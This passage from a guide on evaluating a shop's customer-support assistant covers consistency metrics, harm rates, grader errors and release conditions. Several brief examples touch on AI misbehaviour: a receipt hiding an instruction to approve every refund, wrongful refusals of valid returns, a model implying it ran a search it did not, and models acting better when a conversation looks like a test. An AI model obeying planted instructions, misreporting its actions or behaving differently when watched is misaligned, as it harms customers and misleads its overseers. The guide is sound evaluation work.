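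Faults are easier to reproduce when the assistant always drafts the same reply to the same message. But this helps customers little, because they seldom send identical messages, and changing one word can still change the draft.

Many differences between drafts are harmless. "Queens" and "New York City" were both correct answers for Feynman's birthplace, because Queens is part of New York City. A shop's draft can open with "Sure" or "Yes, of course" and mean the same thing. But the decision, the amount, the deadline and any other fact the customer will act on have to be the same in every draft.

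### pass^k and outcome consistency

If the shop already has a grader that marks drafts right or wrong, it can measure consistency from the marks alone. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k") for τ-bench. It is the probability that all of *k* independent attempts at a case succeed, averaged over the cases. If *c* of *n* attempts at a case succeeded, the unbiased estimate for that case is

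C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. Suppose 7 of 8 attempts succeed. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and 35 of them avoid the failure, so pass^4 is 0.5. Raising 7/8 to the fourth power would give 0.59, and that shortcut is too high on average.

The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For the same case, pass@4 is 1. That measure suits a programmer who can try four pieces of code and keep the one that works, but a customer gets only one draft.

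Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a different measure, outcome consistency. If *p* is the share of successful attempts at a case, outcome consistency is the average over cases of

(2*p* − 1)².

A case scores 1 if its attempts all succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. When calculated from the true success rate, the score equals twice the probability that two attempts get the same result, minus 1.

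Here are both measures for two invented assistants that are each right 90% of the time.

| | Always fails the same tenth of cases | Fails one time in ten on every case |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |

Each customer of the second assistant has a 90% chance of a right answer, so about 10% of customers get a wrong one, not the 57% that a pass^8 of 43% might suggest. The low pass^8 means that few questions reliably get a right answer, so the shop can't solve the problem by sending certain topics to staff.

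Real models show smaller differences of the same kind. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked 12 models 226 questions about satellite images, repeating each question three times. Three of the models had almost the same success rate on a single try, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all three times | Right once or twice | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 174 | 18 | 34 |
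| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 164 | 36 | 26 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 80.7% | 154 | 49 | 23 |

The shop could report its own results this way. The counts separate cases the assistant gets right only some of the time from cases it never gets right, whereas a single consistency score combines them.

A worse fault is that outcome consistency rewards consistent failure. An assistant that wrongly refused every return would score 1. On the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults, the old model Claude 3 Haiku was right only 20.5% of the time but scored 0.761 for consistency, while GPT-5.2 was right 60.3% of the time and scored 0.795, according to Princeton's results pages *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.2*. GPT-5.2 was right almost three times as often, but its consistency score was only slightly higher. Reports of outcome consistency should therefore include the success rate.

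It is also too high when there are few attempts. With *K* attempts per case, its expected value is

(2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*,

where *p* is now the true success rate. The extra term appears because chance moves the observed rate away from the true one, and squaring turns those movements into apparent consistency. With five attempts, the erratic assistant in the invented example would score 0.71 on average instead of 0.64. A case that succeeds half the time would score 0.20 instead of 0, and with two attempts it would score 0.50. To remove the bias, replace the score with

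1 − (1 − score) × *K*/(*K* − 1).

For the erratic assistant, 1 − 0.288 × 1.25 gives back 0.64.

Both measures also count the grader's mistakes against the assistant. Suppose every draft is right but the grader fails a random 5% of them. The assistant's pass^8 would then be 0.95⁸, or 66%. When a case has both passes and failures, a person should therefore read the failed drafts before blaming the assistant.

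### Contradictions between drafts

Right-or-wrong marks need a reference answer, and they don't show how two wrong drafts differ. A direct comparison of the drafts avoids both problems:

1. For each draft, have a language model fill in a short form with the decision, the amount, the deadline and any other fact on which the customer would act. It leaves a field blank if the draft doesn't mention that fact.
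2. Use code to put dates and amounts into a standard form and compare every pair of drafts for the same case. Two drafts contradict each other if both fill in a field and the entries differ.
3. Have a person check every contradiction found.
4. Report the share of cases with any contradiction, and the number of drafts per case.

The customer who asked the shop on 10 May about returning a sealed photo editor should be told that they can return it by 15 May and get €60 back on their own card. Suppose the assistant writes five drafts of this reply.

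| Draft | Decision | Last day | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept | 15 May | €60 |
| 2 | Accept | 15 May | Blank |
| 3 | Accept | 15 May | €60 |
| 4 | Accept | 14 May | €60 |
| 5 | Refuse | Blank | Blank |

Draft 5 contradicts the other four, and draft 4 also contradicts the first three, so 7 of the 10 pairs conflict. Draft 2 omits the amount, but the omission doesn't contradict any other draft. The shop should count omissions separately from contradictions. It should also count separately the pairs where one draft answers and the other hands the case to staff, since neither draft is necessarily wrong.

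Step 3 needs a person because small extraction errors add up. If the model misreads 1% of drafts at random, about 5% of consistent five-draft cases will appear to contain a contradiction.

Using more drafts also makes a test more likely to find a disagreement. If an assistant gives the less common of two answers 10% of the time, two drafts will disagree in 18% of cases, five drafts will include a disagreement in 41%, and eight drafts in 57%. The share of pairs that contradict each other averages 18% however many drafts there are, so it is better for comparing tests with different numbers of drafts.

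Semantic entropy is an alternative that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used in 2024 to detect invented answers. It sorts the drafts into groups with the same meaning and calculates

−Σ *q* ln *q*,

where *q* is each group's share of the drafts. It is 0 if all the drafts mean the same and rises as they scatter. Grouping the five drafts above by decision and date gives shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and an entropy of 0.95.

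Semantic entropy doesn't require anyone to list the important facts beforehand, so it can detect an unexpected difference, such as a restocking fee mentioned in one draft. But it doesn't show which fact changed, and it treats a deadline that is off by one day the same as a refusal. The result also depends on how the grouping model treats a draft that omits something. For a returns policy, where the important facts are few and known, the form is probably more useful. The shop could add semantic entropy to look for disagreements that the form has no field for.

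### Consistent drafts and correct drafts

If two drafts contradict each other on the same facts and rules, at least one is wrong. In the photo editor case, no more than three of the five drafts agree, so at least two are wrong. The shop can calculate a minimum error rate this way without reference answers, so it can run the check on thousands of past messages that nobody has time to mark.

Agreement between answers proves much less, because an assistant can be consistently wrong. In *EarthRecord*, four of the six leading models had more questions with three wrong answers than with mixed results. GPT-6.1 Terra, for instance, was wrong all three times on 40 questions and had mixed results on 20. At the shop, an outdated help page would cause consistent errors like these.

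Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks is far easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, which is true if the company can recognise those tasks. But the shop could catch most random errors by having the assistant write two drafts for each message and passing the case to staff if they contradict each other. For the invented assistant that fails one time in ten on every case, both drafts would be right 81% of the time, they would disagree up to 18% of the time, and both would be wrong 1% of the time. Wrong replies would fall from 10% to at most 1%, and staff would handle nearly a fifth of the messages. For the assistant that always fails the same tenth of cases in the same way, the second draft would add cost without catching any errors.

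### Repeats and paraphrases with 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each model five times on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA test and on the 26 airline tasks. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. Most assistants in real use run with some randomness, so they may be less consistent than these results suggest.

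Outcome consistency was low across the models, and the newest ones weren't reliably better on both tests. Small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so, perhaps because a large model knows more ways to approach a task. Agents also tended to use similar tools on each attempt but in a different order, which matters where a policy says that one step must come before another. (The researchers corrected an error in their outcome consistency calculation after an early preprint, so figures from the first version aren't comparable with later ones.)

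They then had GPT-4o rewrite each task five ways, imitating real customers with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They measured prompt robustness as the success rate on the rewritten tasks divided by the success rate on the originals, capped at 1. Models handled simulated technical failures such as timeouts well, but differed widely in how they handled rewording. GPT-5.2 scored 0.872 on the airline tasks, meaning its success rate dropped from 60.3% to about 53%. Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* gives 0.737 for that older model, a drop from 42.3% to about 31%. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on only 26 tasks.

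Some of the loss may come from rewrites that changed the meaning of the question. In one of the paper's examples, "3 checked bags" became three bags "with me", which sounds like hand luggage, though this example used a stronger rewriting setting than the main tests. At the shop, a rewrite that left out "haven't opened the box" would change the right answer. Someone has to check that each paraphrase still has the same reference answer.

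The ratio can also hide changes, because it compares two averages. If rewording makes ten cases fail and ten others succeed, prompt robustness is a perfect 1, yet twenty customers would get a different result. The shop should compare the two versions of each case instead. It also has to allow for the disagreement that occurs when nothing changes. Suppose 4% of pairs contradict each other when the wording is the same, and 7% do when it differs. Wording then accounts for 3 points. For a yes-or-no decision, that difference estimates the average of

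(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of a yes under the two wordings.

### *Humanity's First Exam*

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports results for newer models on 544 easy questions, grouped into 136 families of four. Each family contains an original question and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change details of a picture. Eighteen models answered every question six times. The strictest score, family pass^4, is the probability that 16 attempts, four at each question in a family, all succeed. For one family it is the product of C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4) over the four questions, where *c* is the number of correct answers in the six attempts at a question.

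| Model | Right on a single try | Four attempts at one question all right | All 16 attempts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of individual attempts, but they answered all 16 attempts correctly for only 85.8% of families on average. Some drop is inevitable because one mistake in 16 fails the whole family. If every attempt had failed independently at these models' average rate, only about 60% of families would have passed. The models did better because their failures tended to recur on the same questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

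Failures were much less closely linked between the variants in a family. On average, the five models got all four attempts at a single question right 95.5% of the time. If failures on the four questions in a family were independent, the models would get every attempt in the family right 0.955⁴, or 83%, of the time, which is close to the actual 85.8%. A model that fails one variant will usually pass the others, so trying a new variant tends to reveal more than repeating an old question. However, the variants aren't strict paraphrases, and some have different right answers. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but models rarely failed the other three.

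The scores don't carry over to customer support, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had answered incorrectly, and 58% of the questions included an image. On text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, but nobody tested how consistent they were.

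Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and a company may lower it to save money. For Gemini 4 Carbon, going from high to low effort reduced the single-try score by less than 5 points but reduced family pass^4 by 17, from 80.5% to 63.1%. Gemini 4 Neon lost nothing. A company that changes this setting should measure consistency again, even if the average score barely moves.

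### The same case for different customers

Yao and colleagues wanted agents to behave consistently when different kinds of users make the same request. To test this, the shop can copy a case and change only details that are irrelevant under its rules, such as the customer's name, spelling, politeness or past orders. The delivery date and the state of the packaging must stay the same, because the rules depend on them.

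The share of contradictory pairs, minus the share for identical messages, shows whether customers get different treatment, but not whether one group regularly does worse. For that, the shop needs to count the disagreements in each direction. Suppose it sends 400 return requests, each under two names. In 14 cases the assistant accepts the return only for the first name, and in 4 only for the second. The paired calculation used earlier for simulated and real customers gives the first name a lead of 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 4.6. A split of 9 and 9 would produce just as many contradictions but no sign that either name had an advantage.

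The same test is worth running on writing style. Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English, but they compared different people having different conversations. Rewriting the same request in two styles removes most other differences between customers, though a language model's rewrite may poorly imitate how people write.

### More cases or more repeats

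The best way to divide a fixed budget depends on what the shop wants to measure. For the average score, if new cases cost nothing, one draft per case is best. But cases cost money to write. If drafts of the same case have a correlation of *r*, the most precise average for the money comes from about

*K* = √( (cost of a case ÷ cost of a draft) × (1 − *r*)/*r* )

drafts per case. With *r* at 0.6, a case that costs €6 to write and a draft that costs €0.25 to produce and mark, *K* is 4. If a person marks each draft for €4, *K* falls to 1.

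Measuring consistency requires at least two drafts per case. Suppose one case in ten is unstable, meaning the assistant gives a different answer 10% of the time, and the shop can generate at most 1,000 drafts.

| Drafts per case | Cases | Unstable cases in the test | Unstable cases found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 50 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 333 | 33 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 20 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 125 | 12.5 | 7.1 |

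For the same total number of drafts, two and three drafts per case find the same number of inconsistent cases, but three per case requires a third fewer cases. Three is therefore a sensible default when cases take work to write. The shop can also send the original message twice and a paraphrase once, so that each case gives one pair of drafts replying to the same wording and two pairs replying to different wordings.

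More repeats make sense where an inconsistent answer would do more harm. With a budget of 1,800 drafts, the shop could use 1,200 to run all 400 of its cases this way. It could use the other 600 to make six more attempts at each of the 100 cases where a customer asks for a refund to a different card. Those cases would then have eight attempts in the original wording, the minimum for estimating pass^8. If the assistant got all eight right in 60 of the 100 cases, the 95% interval for pass^8 would run from about 50% to 70%.

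The shop should choose the cases for extra repeats before it sees any results. Repeating only the cases that have already produced a contradiction is a good way to find the cause, but counting those extra drafts in the overall figures would make the assistant look less consistent than it is.

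## Estimating how often a reply would do harm

To find out how often its assistant would do harm, the invented shop has to decide which errors count as harmful, then find the few drafts that contain them among thousands that are harmless.

### Naming and grading the harms

The shop should write its list of harms before it reads any test results, because people who have seen the assistant's errors may be tempted to call them minor.

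| Kind of harm | Example | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| False promise of a refund | Agrees to refund €60 for an opened program | Medium |
| Disclosure of another customer's data | Gives the delivery address on someone else's order | High |
| Unsafe product advice | Tells a customer to keep charging headphones whose battery has swollen | High |
| Wrongful refusal | Refuses to take back a sealed €15 cable on day 20 | Low |

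Testers grade the severity of each draft by what would happen if the customer acted on it. Low severity means a loss of less than €20 that staff can easily put right, and medium means a larger loss. High means an injury, a leak of personal data or money sent to the wrong person, so the draft that offered €140 on a sister's card is high.

The list includes wrongful refusals because an assistant that refused every customer would otherwise look perfectly safe. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with business records, 165 tasks prohibit certain actions or changes. Nemotron Super 3 120B followed the prohibitions in 95.2% of these tasks, more than any other model, but ranked 14th of 16 overall.

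Rabanser and colleagues give a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1.0. If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the most severe violation counts. They then calculate

risk = share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations.

Suppose 4% of one assistant's drafts do low-severity harm and 1% of another's do high-severity harm. Both have a risk of 0.01. In a shop that answers 10,000 messages a month, the first would wrongly refuse 400 small returns and the second would leak 100 customers' addresses. Few managers would think these equally bad. The weights are a convention, so the shop should report the number of harmful drafts at each severity grade as well as any combined figure.

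The safety score in the same study is 1 minus the risk. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their overall reliability score, an average of consistency, predictability and robustness, because averaging would hide rare disasters. If an agent scored 0.80 on each of those three and did catastrophic harm in 1% of tasks, its safety score would be 0.99, and including it would raise the average to 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues instead make it a hard constraint that safety must not worsen. In their τ-bench conversations, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and high-severity violations were rare.

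### Harm rates in a working support service

In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) measured harm in live customer support at the company T-Tech, whose assistant answers questions about bonuses for inviting friends. They set a limit of 5% for critical errors before release. Trained assessors reviewed random samples of real conversations without knowing which version of the assistant had written the replies. An error counted if at least three of five assessors put it in the same category.

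| Version | Conversations reviewed | Critical errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to imitate a stronger model | 800 | 3.1% | 2.1% to 4.6% |
| Rewarded partly for matching staff reply templates | 800 | 2.8% | 1.8% to 4.1% |
| Rewarded mainly for claims its sources supported | 800 | 0.9% | 0.4% to 1.8% |
| The same version in a later test | 722 segments | 0.7% | 0.3% to 1.6% |

All three versions met the limit. The first and third closed about the same share of conversations without staff (82.2% and 84.4%), so comparing those shares would not have shown that one made critical errors more than three times as often as the other.

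Errors of any kind were much more common. Assessors found at least one error in 9.3% of the chosen version's interactions during the later test, and in 12.1% of the 13,615 consultations they reviewed in the first weeks after launch. The assistant could only look things up, so these rates are little guide to how an assistant that issues refunds would perform. A 5% limit would also allow the invented shop 500 critical errors a month.

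Rates from different companies are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the standard of review. *One note in three* (2026) checked medical notes written by three AI products already in use. Reviewers found fault with 28% to 97% of the same notes, depending on the standard. Under the strict standard of proof, a review panel rejected about nine in ten suspected errors. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for inspecting customer service agents, counts only confirmed defects, so it calls its defect rate a lower bound. T-Tech's three-of-five rule probably has a similar effect, because it excludes errors that only two assessors noticed.

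Small samples make comparisons between versions even harder. In *PresenceBench* (2026), people checked 360 replies from language models and found 13 safety failures (3.6%). One configuration failed 6 times in 72 and another once in 72. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points, so the second configuration might not have been safer. T-Tech had 800 conversations per version, which was enough to distinguish a rate of 0.9% from one of 3.1%.

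### What a test with no failures proves

If a share *p* of drafts is harmful, the probability that *n* independent test cases produce no harmful draft is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

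By the rule of three, if none of *n* test cases produces a harmful reply, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3/*n*. After 300 cases with no harm, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 harmful replies a month for a shop that answers 10,000 messages a month. The formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* also gives limits for other confidence levels. At 99%, the limit is about 4.6/*n*, or 1.5% for the same 300 cases.

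If one draft is harmful, the limit is the rate at which a test would have only a 5% chance of finding no more than one:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05,

or roughly *p* ≈ 4.74/*n*. The same reasoning works for any number of failures and gives what statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson limit, which *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies to the errors of model graders.

| Limit on harmful drafts | Harmful replies per 10,000 messages | Cases needed with no failure | Cases needed with one failure |
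|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

The shop has to choose one of these designs before it starts. Suppose it plans 299 cases but, if it sees one failure, adds 174 more and passes the assistant if they produce no further failures. An assistant with a true harm rate of 1% would pass this two-step test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Starting again with fresh cases after each failed test raises the chance further. If each test has 300 cases and the fixes made between tests don't work, the same assistant has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three tests. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes this bias in legal work, where reviewers repeat a sampling test until the result indicates that they have found enough of the relevant documents.

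The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. If the shop's 100 requests for a refund to a different card produce no harmful draft, the rate on such requests could still be as high as about 3%. Drafting five replies to each request wouldn't lower that limit to 0.6%, because replies to the same request tend to fail together.

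How much a finding of no harm means also depends on how well the testers looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that recorded no harm to ask how thoroughly it checked for harm. If reviewers catch only a share *c* of harmful drafts, the limit becomes 3/(*nc*). With *c* at 80% and no harm found in 300 cases, the rate could still be as high as 1.25%.

How much a clean test should change someone's mind depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possible rates, one twice the other. After *n* clean cases, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by a factor of

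[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ,

where *p* is the higher rate. Suppose the shop thinks 1% and 0.5% equally likely and then runs 520 clean cases. The probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only from 50% to 44%. Kaur applied this reasoning to eight public safety tests and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

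### Why graders struggle with rare harm

Reading 30,000 drafts is too much for most support teams, so the shop will want a model grader to look for harm. Suppose the assistant replies to 10,000 past messages and 50 of the drafts are harmful. Suppose also that the grader flags 90% of harmful drafts (its catch rate) and 2% of harmless ones (its false alarm rate). It then flags 45 of the 50 harmful drafts and 199 of the 9,950 harmless ones, so only 45 of the 244 flagged drafts, or 18%, are harmful.

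The same grader would look much better if harm were common.

| Harmful drafts in 10,000 | Flagged | Share of flagged drafts that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 640 | 70% |
| 50 | 244 | 18% |
| 5 | about 204 | 2% |

A manager who took flags for harm would report a harm rate of 2.44%, nearly five times the true 0.5%. The correction used earlier for pass rates would recover the right answer if the shop knew the grader's error rates exactly:

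(2.44% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 0.5%.

But if the false alarm rate is really 1.6%, the estimated rate of harmful replies is about 0.95%, and if it is 2.4%, the estimate is about 0.05%. To measure a false alarm rate of 2% to within 0.4 percentage points, people would have to mark about 4,700 harmless drafts.

Real graders may be less accurate than this. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) planted rule violations in 318 simulated contact-centre conversations. GPT-5 caught 78% to 84% of the violations, depending on the industry. On turns with no violation, it gave the right verdict and named the right guideline about 92% of the time. A grader that caught 80% of harmful drafts and wrongly flagged 8% of the rest would flag 836 of the shop's 10,000 drafts, and only 40 of those, or about 5%, would be harmful. Those figures are probably too pessimistic for the shop, because *CompliBench* searched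 for violations that a model grader would miss, some of the 8% were correct verdicts that named the wrong guideline, and GPT-5 is no longer among the best models.

### Reviewing the flagged drafts and a sample of the rest

The shop can instead use the grader to decide what people read first:

1. People read all 244 flagged drafts and confirm that 45 are harmful.
2. They read a random sample of the other 9,756 drafts, to find out how many harmful ones the grader missed.
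3. The shop adds the two results.

Suppose people read 1,000 unflagged drafts and find no harm. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the 9,756 unflagged drafts, or about 29, could still be harmful. An exact calculation, which accounts for the sample covering a tenth of a fixed pool, gives 27. The shop can therefore say that between 45 and 72 of its 10,000 drafts are harmful. The true number in this example is 50, including five unflagged drafts, and a sample of 1,000 has a 58% chance of missing all five.

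Step 2 is essential. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that reading selected items, however many, can't put a useful limit on what the selection missed. It also proves that the number of unselected items someone must read is proportional to the size of the pool divided by the number of misses to be ruled out. To lower its limit from 27 missed drafts to nine, the shop would have to read about 2,500 unflagged drafts. It should settle the grader's settings and the sample size before anyone reads the sample, because the guarantee doesn't cover a grader adjusted to fit the results.

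A grader can miss many of the harmful drafts even when only a small share of the drafts it leaves unflagged are harmful. In the shop's case, 27 misses would be less than 0.3% of the unflagged drafts, but the grader would have caught only 45 of 72 harmful drafts, or 63%. Lawyers who search large collections of documents use a similar measure, elusion, which is the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in that field on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of 2 percentage points. For the shop, 2 percentage points of the unflagged drafts would be 195 drafts, more than twice the 72 harmful drafts in the whole test.

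Mistakes by the human reviewers matter more in the sample than among the flagged drafts. Each draft in the sample represents almost ten others, so marking one harmless draft as harmful adds about ten to the estimate. A second person should check every draft that the first marks as harmful.

People read 1,244 drafts in all. If they had read that many random drafts instead, they would have found about six harmful ones, with a 95% interval for the harm rate from 0.2% to 1.0%. The two-stage method gives an upper limit of about 0.9% for future messages, which is only slightly lower because it must allow for harm the grader missed. The main gain is that developers have 45 harmful drafts to learn from instead of about six.

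### Hard cases and ordinary traffic

Ordinary messages seldom test an assistant's limits, so the shop also writes cases that do. A customer might insist four times on a refund for an opened program and threaten a bad review. Another might claim that "your colleague already approved" a refund to a sister's card. A third might ask for an exception after missing the returns deadline by two days because of a hospital stay. An attached receipt might contain a hidden instruction to approve every refund.

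As with the policy rules, each hard case needs a matching case in which the customer is right. An agent that gives in less often will resist more false claims but also reject more valid corrections, as *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) points out. The paper therefore combines the two rates, using signal detection theory to measure separately how well an agent distinguishes valid corrections from false claims and how readily it gives in overall. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of support tickets that open with the same message but have different facts and different correct outcomes. In its 15,571 conversations, every model had severe trouble when customers corrected themselves or when the written policy had a gap. The shop should add a test case in which a customer first gives the delivery date as 13 March and then corrects it to 3 March.

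The failure rate on hard cases depends on how hard their author made them. Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026), in *SciIntBench*, asked 16 models to help with scientific misconduct and worded each request in four ways, from open to disguised. The models refused 79% of the most open requests and 28% of the most disguised ones. A tester could therefore have reported a failure rate of 21% or 72% for the same models and misconduct, and neither figure would show how often such requests arrive.

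The shop can estimate how often customers will encounter failures by weighting the failure rate for each kind of message by its share of traffic, as it did with success rates. These figures are invented.

| Kind of message | Share of messages | Harmful drafts in the test | Harmful replies per 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 2% | 5 of 100 | 10 |
| False premise | 1.5% | 10 of 100 | 15 |
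| Request for an exception | 1% | 15 of 100 | 15 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.01% | 30 of 100 | 0.3 |
| Everything else | 95.49% | 1 of 1,000 | 9.5 |

The assistant fails 15% of the hard cases, but the estimated harm rate in real traffic is 0.5%, or about 50 replies a month. Requests for exceptions cause fifty times as many harmful replies as hidden instructions, although the assistant fails them half as often. The estimate for ordinary messages is the least certain. The assistant failed one of 1,000 ordinary cases, but the true rate could be as high as 0.47%, which would mean 45 harmful replies a month instead of 9.5. Adding ordinary cases would therefore improve the overall estimate more than adding hard ones.

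*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) studied agents that retried partly completed tasks, mostly in a shopping application. An estimated 24.6% of these attempts did further harm, such as repeating an action or emptying the customer's cart. If 0.2% of the invented shop's messages led to an interrupted refund, and its assistant did further harm in 24.6% of those cases, the same calculation would give about five harmful outcomes per 10,000 messages. That rate is low, but it is enough to justify a check for duplicate refunds.

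Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the two kinds of test at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the rate of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Their alternative was a set of "challenging prompts" that had caused trouble before. For kinds of bad reply whose rate later changed by at least half, the ordinary conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time and the challenging prompts 54%, hardly better than a coin toss. (In forecasting GPT-5.4's actual rates, however, the method did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, because many rates barely moved.)

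Some of the forecasts were badly wrong. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on replies where the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the rate after release was 35.2. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the test system and the live one. A shop that tests on a copy of its account database should therefore make sure the copy fails and times out as the real one does.

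Hard cases can also be unrealistic in a way that changes the model's behaviour. In the same study, GPT-5.2 correctly classified conversations from traditional tests as tests at least 98.9% of the time, but classified only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. A model may behave better in a conversation that looks like a test than it would with a customer. Hard cases adapted from real complaints are less likely to have this problem than invented ones.

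Hard cases are still better for finding out what can go wrong, and each needs several drafts when used this way. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave a small model each harmful request 20 times. A single reply matched the majority verdict for 92.5% of requests, and using three replies raised this to 95%.

Weighting by frequency works for customers who don't know the assistant's weaknesses, but it can fail badly with people who do. If someone posts a hidden instruction that works 30% of the time, the shop might receive 100 copies the next month instead of one, and send 30 harmful replies instead of 0.3. For attacks, the shop should consider the failure rate itself and the most damage one success could do.

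### Failures too rare to sample

Some harms are so serious that even one in 100,000 messages would matter, and a plain test would need about 300,000 cases with no harmful replies to rule out that rate. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations where failure is likely and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, as the shop does with its groups. Other methods get more information from each message.

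Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each test message's probability of producing a harmful reply, even if its replies are usually safe. They then extrapolate from the riskiest messages to rarer ones. If one message in *n* has a probability of harm of at least *p*, −ln *p* tends to shrink by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose one of the shop's messages in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Then −ln *p* falls by one third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Another fall of one third gives 3.07, so one message in 10,000 should have at least a 4.6% chance of a harmful reply.

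Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten riskiest messages in each test. When they used 900 messages to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are accurate enough to warn of a problem, but too rough to show that a rate is below a limit. They assume that customers will send the same kinds of messages as those in the test.

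Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, monitor replies as the model writes them and draw more samples from those that seem to be heading toward harm. A company that rents its model usually can't do this, because the method requires access to the model's internal calculations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers events with probabilities as low as one in a billion and describes breaking such an event into a chain of more likely steps. For example, if each of three steps has a 1% chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance of all three is one in a million.

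All these methods need a way to recognise harm with almost no false alarms. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful text, which needs no grader. If the shop instead generated thousands of drafts per message and had its model grader mark them, a false alarm rate of 2% would hide a true risk of 0.1%. Code that checks the card in a refund instruction raises far fewer false alarms, so refunds to the wrong card suit these forecasts much better than vague promises in the text of a reply.

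## Deciding whether to release, and testing again after changes

Once a company has measured accuracy, consistency and harm, it has to decide whether the results are good enough for release. It should set the standard before the test, for the same reason that it lists the harms beforehand.

### Release conditions

GitHub wanted to reduce false alarms in its password-detection system, and it set conditions in advance for releasing a new version. The share of real passwords the version caught had to stay within a chosen range, and it had to be fast, cheap and dependable enough to run. A version that missed too many passwords would not advance, even if it removed the most false alarms.

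The invented shop wants its assistant to reply directly to customers on all topics. It sets minimums for accuracy and consistency, and the lower end of each 95% interval must be above the minimum. It also sets a maximum for harmful drafts, and the upper end of that interval must be below it. It sets a range for abstentions because an assistant that almost never abstains is probably guessing, and one that abstains on a quarter of ordinary questions leaves staff with most of the work.

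No single score can replace these conditions. Microsoft recommends a main score for business chatbots that averages the share of expected tool calls the agent made and the share of expected details it supplied in those calls. In its sample output, an agent that also supplied unexpected details still scored a perfect 1.0. An assistant that made the right refund and then a second, wrong one would pass by that score.

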